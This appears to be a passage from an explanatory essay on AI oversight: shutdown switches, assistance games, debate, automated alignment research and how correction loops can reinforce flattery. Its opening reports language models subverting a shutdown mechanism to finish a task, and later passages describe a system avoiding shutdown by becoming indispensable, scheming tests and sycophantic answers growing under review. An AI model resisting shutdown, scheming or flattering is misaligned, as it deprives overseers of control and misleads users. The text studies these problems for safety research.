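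It is also difficult to make a trained model follow such a rule. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. Developers usually intend the system prompt to take priority, so a model may not rank instructions as its designers intended.

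### Whether people will use the switch

If a system obeys people no matter how much data it has or how confident it is, they can stop the harm from a wrong reward. But they still have to notice that something is wrong.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) proved that a system does no harm on average if it shuts down when told to, shutting it down does not itself cause harm, and it ensures that people are vigilant. Vigilant people ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping is better than continuing. Nayebi proved that even a perfectly obedient system can do harm on average if people approve the wrong actions.

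Systematic errors make people less likely to object in exactly the cases where those errors have misled the learner. Suppose a chatbot shows a person a flattering answer before using it, and the person can reject it in favour of the correct one. If flattery sways this person as it swayed the raters, they reject the flattering answer only 27% of the time at β = 1. At β = 3, they follow their mistaken impression more reliably and reject it only 5% of the time.

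People can also stop a system that has understood them correctly. An assistant that knew the procrastinator Alice cared about her paper might schedule the work for the first morning. Alice, who would rather start tomorrow, could put it off each day until the deadline. If the assistant must always obey, it can't help her overcome the error it has identified.

The condition that shutdown be harmless is hard to meet once people depend on a system. Someone might keep using a flawed system to manage their savings because switching it off would leave bills unpaid. Carey and Everitt note that a system that obeys every command could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable in this way. They also acknowledge that their approach requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. Such supervision becomes even less practical once a system makes more decisions than anyone can review.

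## Whether continuing correction is enough

A reward learner may not need constant supervision. It can start with a wrong reward and improve if people can see what it has done, object when they dislike it and answer further questions. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, which describes the same video-clip method as Christiano and colleagues, argues that asking people repeatedly makes training safer because they can spot undesired behaviour and correct it while training continues.

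Drivers rely on correction in a similar way, steering back whenever the car drifts instead of planning every turn before they set off. But a driver can see the road and knows the destination, whereas someone correcting a reward learner may not recognise a bad result or yet know what they want.

### Assistance games and the correction loop

Researchers use assistance games to study this kind of interaction. In these games, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The assistant has to infer it from what the person does, including how they react to its actions. The off-switch game is a very small example.

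Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger assistance game in a version of Minecraft. The assistant helped people build houses without seeing the plans, with more than 10^400 houses possible. In one case it built the walls too tall. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others. People rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

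The correction loop has four steps:

1. The system acts on its current estimate of the reward.
2. The person sees the result and objects, repairs it or lets it stand.
3. The learner works out how likely that response would be under each candidate reward, and updates its estimate.
4. The system acts on the new estimate.

The third step also depends on the human model. A broken block could mean that the wall is too tall, that the person wants a window there, or that they hit the wrong block. An assistant that expected frequent slips might put the block back. The learner has to interpret even inaction, since a person who leaves a result alone may like it or may have missed a flaw.

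Laidlaw and colleagues therefore needed a good model of how people build. A model that approximates Boltzmann rationality predicted real players' actions poorly and finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. The final assistant learned from a model that combined planning with imitation of five real players.

### How a learner can misread a correction

A person can respond sensibly and still fail to correct a learner that has the wrong model of humans. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked, and two more will complete the structure. The person wants either an L, which needs one block on top and one at the side, or a shape that needs both blocks at the side.

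The robot assumes that the person places blocks as if working alone and never makes a mistake. Someone who wanted the L could place either block first, so they would start at the side half the time, while someone who wanted the other shape would always start there. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds against the L.

Suppose the robot initially gives the L a probability of 75%, but the person wants the other shape. They place a block at the side, which lowers that probability only to 60%, so the robot adds the last block on top and completes an L. If the person had started on top instead, the robot would have added a block at the side and also completed an L. So no move gets the person the shape they want. This happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the L, and assuming a more reliable person does not help.

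Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that expects the person to choose moves partly to inform it. Such a person would build on top to signal that they wanted the L, so the robot infers from a block at the side that they want the other shape. If both are fully rational, one move is enough to correct the robot, however confident it was.

This robot can also go wrong, because people don't always try to teach. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared a robot that expects teaching with one that expects people just to pursue their goals. They proved that, under fairly general assumptions, mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is at least as harmful as the opposite mistake. They then tested both robots on recordings of 60 people moving around a coloured grid. Some of these people knew that a learner would watch. The robot that expected ordinary behaviour did slightly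 better even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Only 70% of those people fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone just pursuing the goal.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control even if the model is inaccurate. This helps when the robot starts out confidently wrong, but it also makes the robot more sensitive to moves that meant nothing. They tested their method only on the block example, without human participants.

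*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports a similar problem with people who are still learning what they like. In its simulations, a robot that ignored this learning was worse than no help in almost every case. Modelling the learning usually helped, even when the model was wrong, and one simple model worked for all the simulated people who learned imperfectly. So a reward learner can benefit from corrections without an exact model of the person, as long as its model includes the main reason the person's choices change.

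*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. In an assistance game, the system can be unsure which reward function a person has, but it assumes they have one. Joe's corrections would depend on the cafeteria counter just as his choices do, so more corrections wouldn't uncover a stable preference.

### When correction works

Correction works best when people later recognise a bad result, their errors are independent and they can undo the harm. All three conditions held for the wall in Minecraft. The player could see that it was too tall, had no reason to repeat an earlier mistake about its height, and could break the extra blocks.

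The flattery example shows why it matters that people later recognize their mistakes. Suppose a learner has 1,000 comparisons that people made immediately after reading the answers, and the correct answer won 27% of them. A month later, after people have seen the results of the advice, the correct answer wins 73%. A learner that weights all the ratings equally will need more than 1,000 later ratings before it ranks the correct answer first. If the designer has it use only the later ratings, 30 will almost always be enough.

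Like trusting slower choices, relying on continuing correction depends on an assumption that isn't always true. People forget, and some never find out that the advice was wrong.

Extra reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five people check a piece of work, and each misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about 0.03% of the time (0.2^5).

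Now suppose that 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a shared blind spot, such as a misconception they all learned at school. In 15% of cases nobody can see the flaw. In the other 85%, each reviewer misses it about 6% of the time, independently of the others. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but the probability that all five miss it is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059^5 ≈ 15%

That is nearly 500 times higher than with independent errors. A second reviewer reduces the failure rate from 20% to about 15.3%, and further reviewers lower it by almost nothing. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because their individual error rates are the same in both cases.

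Even when people notice a bad pattern, they may notice it too late. If it takes them a week, software that makes ten decisions a day will have made 70 by then, and software that makes 10,000 a day will have made 70,000. Some of the harm, such as savings already spent, may be impossible to undo.

### What happened when people checked an AI's answers

Research on scalable oversight aims to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and its experiments give some evidence about how well people recognise mistakes. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. This encouraging result suggested that people could catch a chatbot's errors by cross-examining it.

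Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest among people who sent none. People may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusted the chatbot when they didn't. The transcripts can't confirm this, because people probably also ask more about harder questions. The pattern did not appear in a second task with long stories that nobody had time to read in full.

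Someone can do well with this strategy even if they never catch an error by questioning the chatbot. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and accepts the chatbot's answers to the rest, and the chatbot is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. Together they score 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%, 5 points better than the chatbot alone. If the chatbot improves to 99%, the person adds only 0.2 points. Once the chatbot knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing, although the chatbot may still get other questions wrong.

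Recchia and colleagues then asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Few of them could answer the questions unaided. Each person answered four with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it freely scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had just accepted its answers. Others, who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

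The arguments for both sides did help when the model was wrong. People also found the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases that the model had initially got wrong. Recchia and colleagues examined those conversations and found that the model had switched to the right answer by itself in 20 of them. In 40 others, people had caught it contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model whose false beliefs are consistent.

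The main experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial opinion, read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, about the same as the 75% that GPT-4 scored alone.

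In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing the research. Their confidence in its right answers increased more, so the research did help them distinguish the two. But many participants said they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

That reasoning has some merit, because if a search would sometimes expose a wrong answer, finding nothing is weak evidence that the answer is right. But people who weighed their research correctly would lose a lot of confidence whenever they found a contradiction, so average confidence in the wrong answers, measured in log-odds as in the study, should have fallen. It rose instead, which suggests that people overestimated how strong the evidence from a failed search was.

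Poor help was part of the difficulty. When GPT-4 had been wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues also point out that they tested simple methods with non-experts, and stronger methods or expert reviewers might do better. Both models are now several generations old. Newer ones could write better research questions, but they also give people more reason to trust an answer they can't check.

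### Debate that tolerates some human errors

Debate is a more elaborate method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. One defends a claim by breaking it into smaller claims, and the other attacks the weakest one, so the judge only has to settle a narrow question. But if people reliably get certain narrow questions wrong, a dishonest system can steer the argument towards those questions.

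*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to tolerate such errors. The method assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The attacker may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the judge's answers with any others. The defender can then win only with an argument that would survive errors on that scale. For example, if the case for a bridge's safety depended on a single judgement about the steel, the attacker would replace that judgement and win.

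The attacker's set could be far too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of the attacker and asking it about each question as it comes up, resetting it each time so it can't adapt its answers. Random test questions would show whether the copy overrules the judge too often. The mathematical guarantee assumes debaters with unlimited ability, and Irving is less sure what happens with realistic ones.

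A larger difficulty is deciding which set of questions ε should be measured over. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet. But debaters trained to win may learn to ask strange questions, and half of those could come from the 1% that people get wrong. The judge would then be wrong half the time, even though the original estimate of 1% was correct for the questions people normally meet.

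In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could measure ε when many important questions have no known answers to check against. Dai also worried that the rule might defeat true claims. If there are a million possible questions and ε is 1%, the attacker can overwrite 10,000 answers. A dispute about one bridge may involve only a few hundred answers, so the attacker could overwrite all of them.

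Measuring ε against the questions that arise in the debate would avoid this, because the attacker could then overwrite only a small part of the relevant evidence. Developers can observe these questions but would still have to assume that people rarely get them wrong.

Irving replied that developers have roughly two ways to set ε. In some cases, they can have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions to see how often the ordinary judges were wrong. They can also raise ε until debate stops producing useful work, then lower it slightly, though Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

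The first option finds only the errors that extra time and expertise remove. If judges disagree with the experts on 4% of questions, and both give the same wrong answer on another 3%, the estimate will be 4% when the true rate is 7%. The second option shows how much error the method can tolerate and still be useful, but not how much error people make.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, was more hopeful about correction and argued that AI systems should study the errors in human feedback, including the effects of tiredness, stress and manipulation. He thought a system whose values were already close enough to the right ones would want to do this well, and could help build a successor whose values were closer still. This might work if developers knew how close the values had to be and could test for it, but a learner that has mistaken flattery for a value has no reason to investigate it as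 an error.

### Correlated evidence in automated research

Some developers hope to give AI systems this kind of correction on a large scale by having AI agents do much of the safety research, with each generation helping to assess whether the next is safe to use. The UK AI Security Institute paper *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

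They are most concerned about research tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to misjudge, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a system's behaviour in the real world. If agents learn such tasks from human approval, they will learn to produce work that looks right to people, and the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.

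Other mistakes may be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to review, and eventually they may use arguments that people can't follow.

Combining results can also create too much confidence if they share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, but that all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose, as with the five reviewers, that each paper would wrongly clear a scheming system 20% of the time and would always clear a safe one, and that the initial probability of scheming is 10%. If the papers' errors are independent, ten favourable results reduce that probability to about 1 in 88 million.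 If 15 of the 20 percentage points come from an error in the shared theory, which would mislead all ten papers at once, the same results reduce it only to 1.6%.

Agents that share training data and parameters are likely to share errors, and the people reviewing them have biases in common. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate can solve this yet, because existing versions have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain judgements that depend on one another. They suggest borrowing engineering methods for mapping how pieces of safety evidence are connected. They also propose testing oversight methods on problems that experts can judge but the participants can't.

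Science usually recovers from shared errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing works well in fields like physics, but they argue that safety research can't rely on it in the same way, because people might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

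This is a good argument against relying on correction for the most dangerous decisions. It is weaker for ordinary decisions, where a bad release may annoy users for a week before the developer withdraws it. Safety researchers can also learn from failures in weaker systems, although Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods that work on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones.

### Which errors grow under correction

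A correction loop can remove one kind of error while increasing another. Suppose a chatbot's answers are 89% correct, 10% obviously wrong and 1% flattering but wrong. After each round of review, the developer retrains it so that the odds of one kind of answer relative to another are multiplied by the ratio of how often reviewers prefer each. Reviewers prefer a correct answer to an obviously wrong one ten times as often as the reverse. But, as in the flattery example, they choose the flattering answer over the correct one 73% of the time, so each round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer relative to a correct one by about 2.7.

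| Rounds of correction | Obviously wrong | Flattering but wrong | All wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.9% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | practically none | 62% | 62% |

The first round of correction removes nearly two-thirds of the errors. By the fifth round, however, most answers are wrong, even though reviewers see almost nothing they would call a mistake.

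A more capable system can help people judge answers better. It can run a program before anyone relies on it, or it can set out the best case for each answer. The second approach helped people in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment when the model was wrong. Correction should therefore get better at removing mistakes that have visible results or that an independent test can expose. But a more capable system is also better at finding answers that appeal to a bias all its reviewers share, and correction then reinforces that bias.

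The outcome depends heavily on when and how people judge. If the reviewers in this example judged the answers after seeing the results of the advice, and preferred the correct one 73% of the time, the odds of a flattering answer would shrink by the same factor of 2.7 in each round. After five rounds, less than 0.01% of answers would be flattering.
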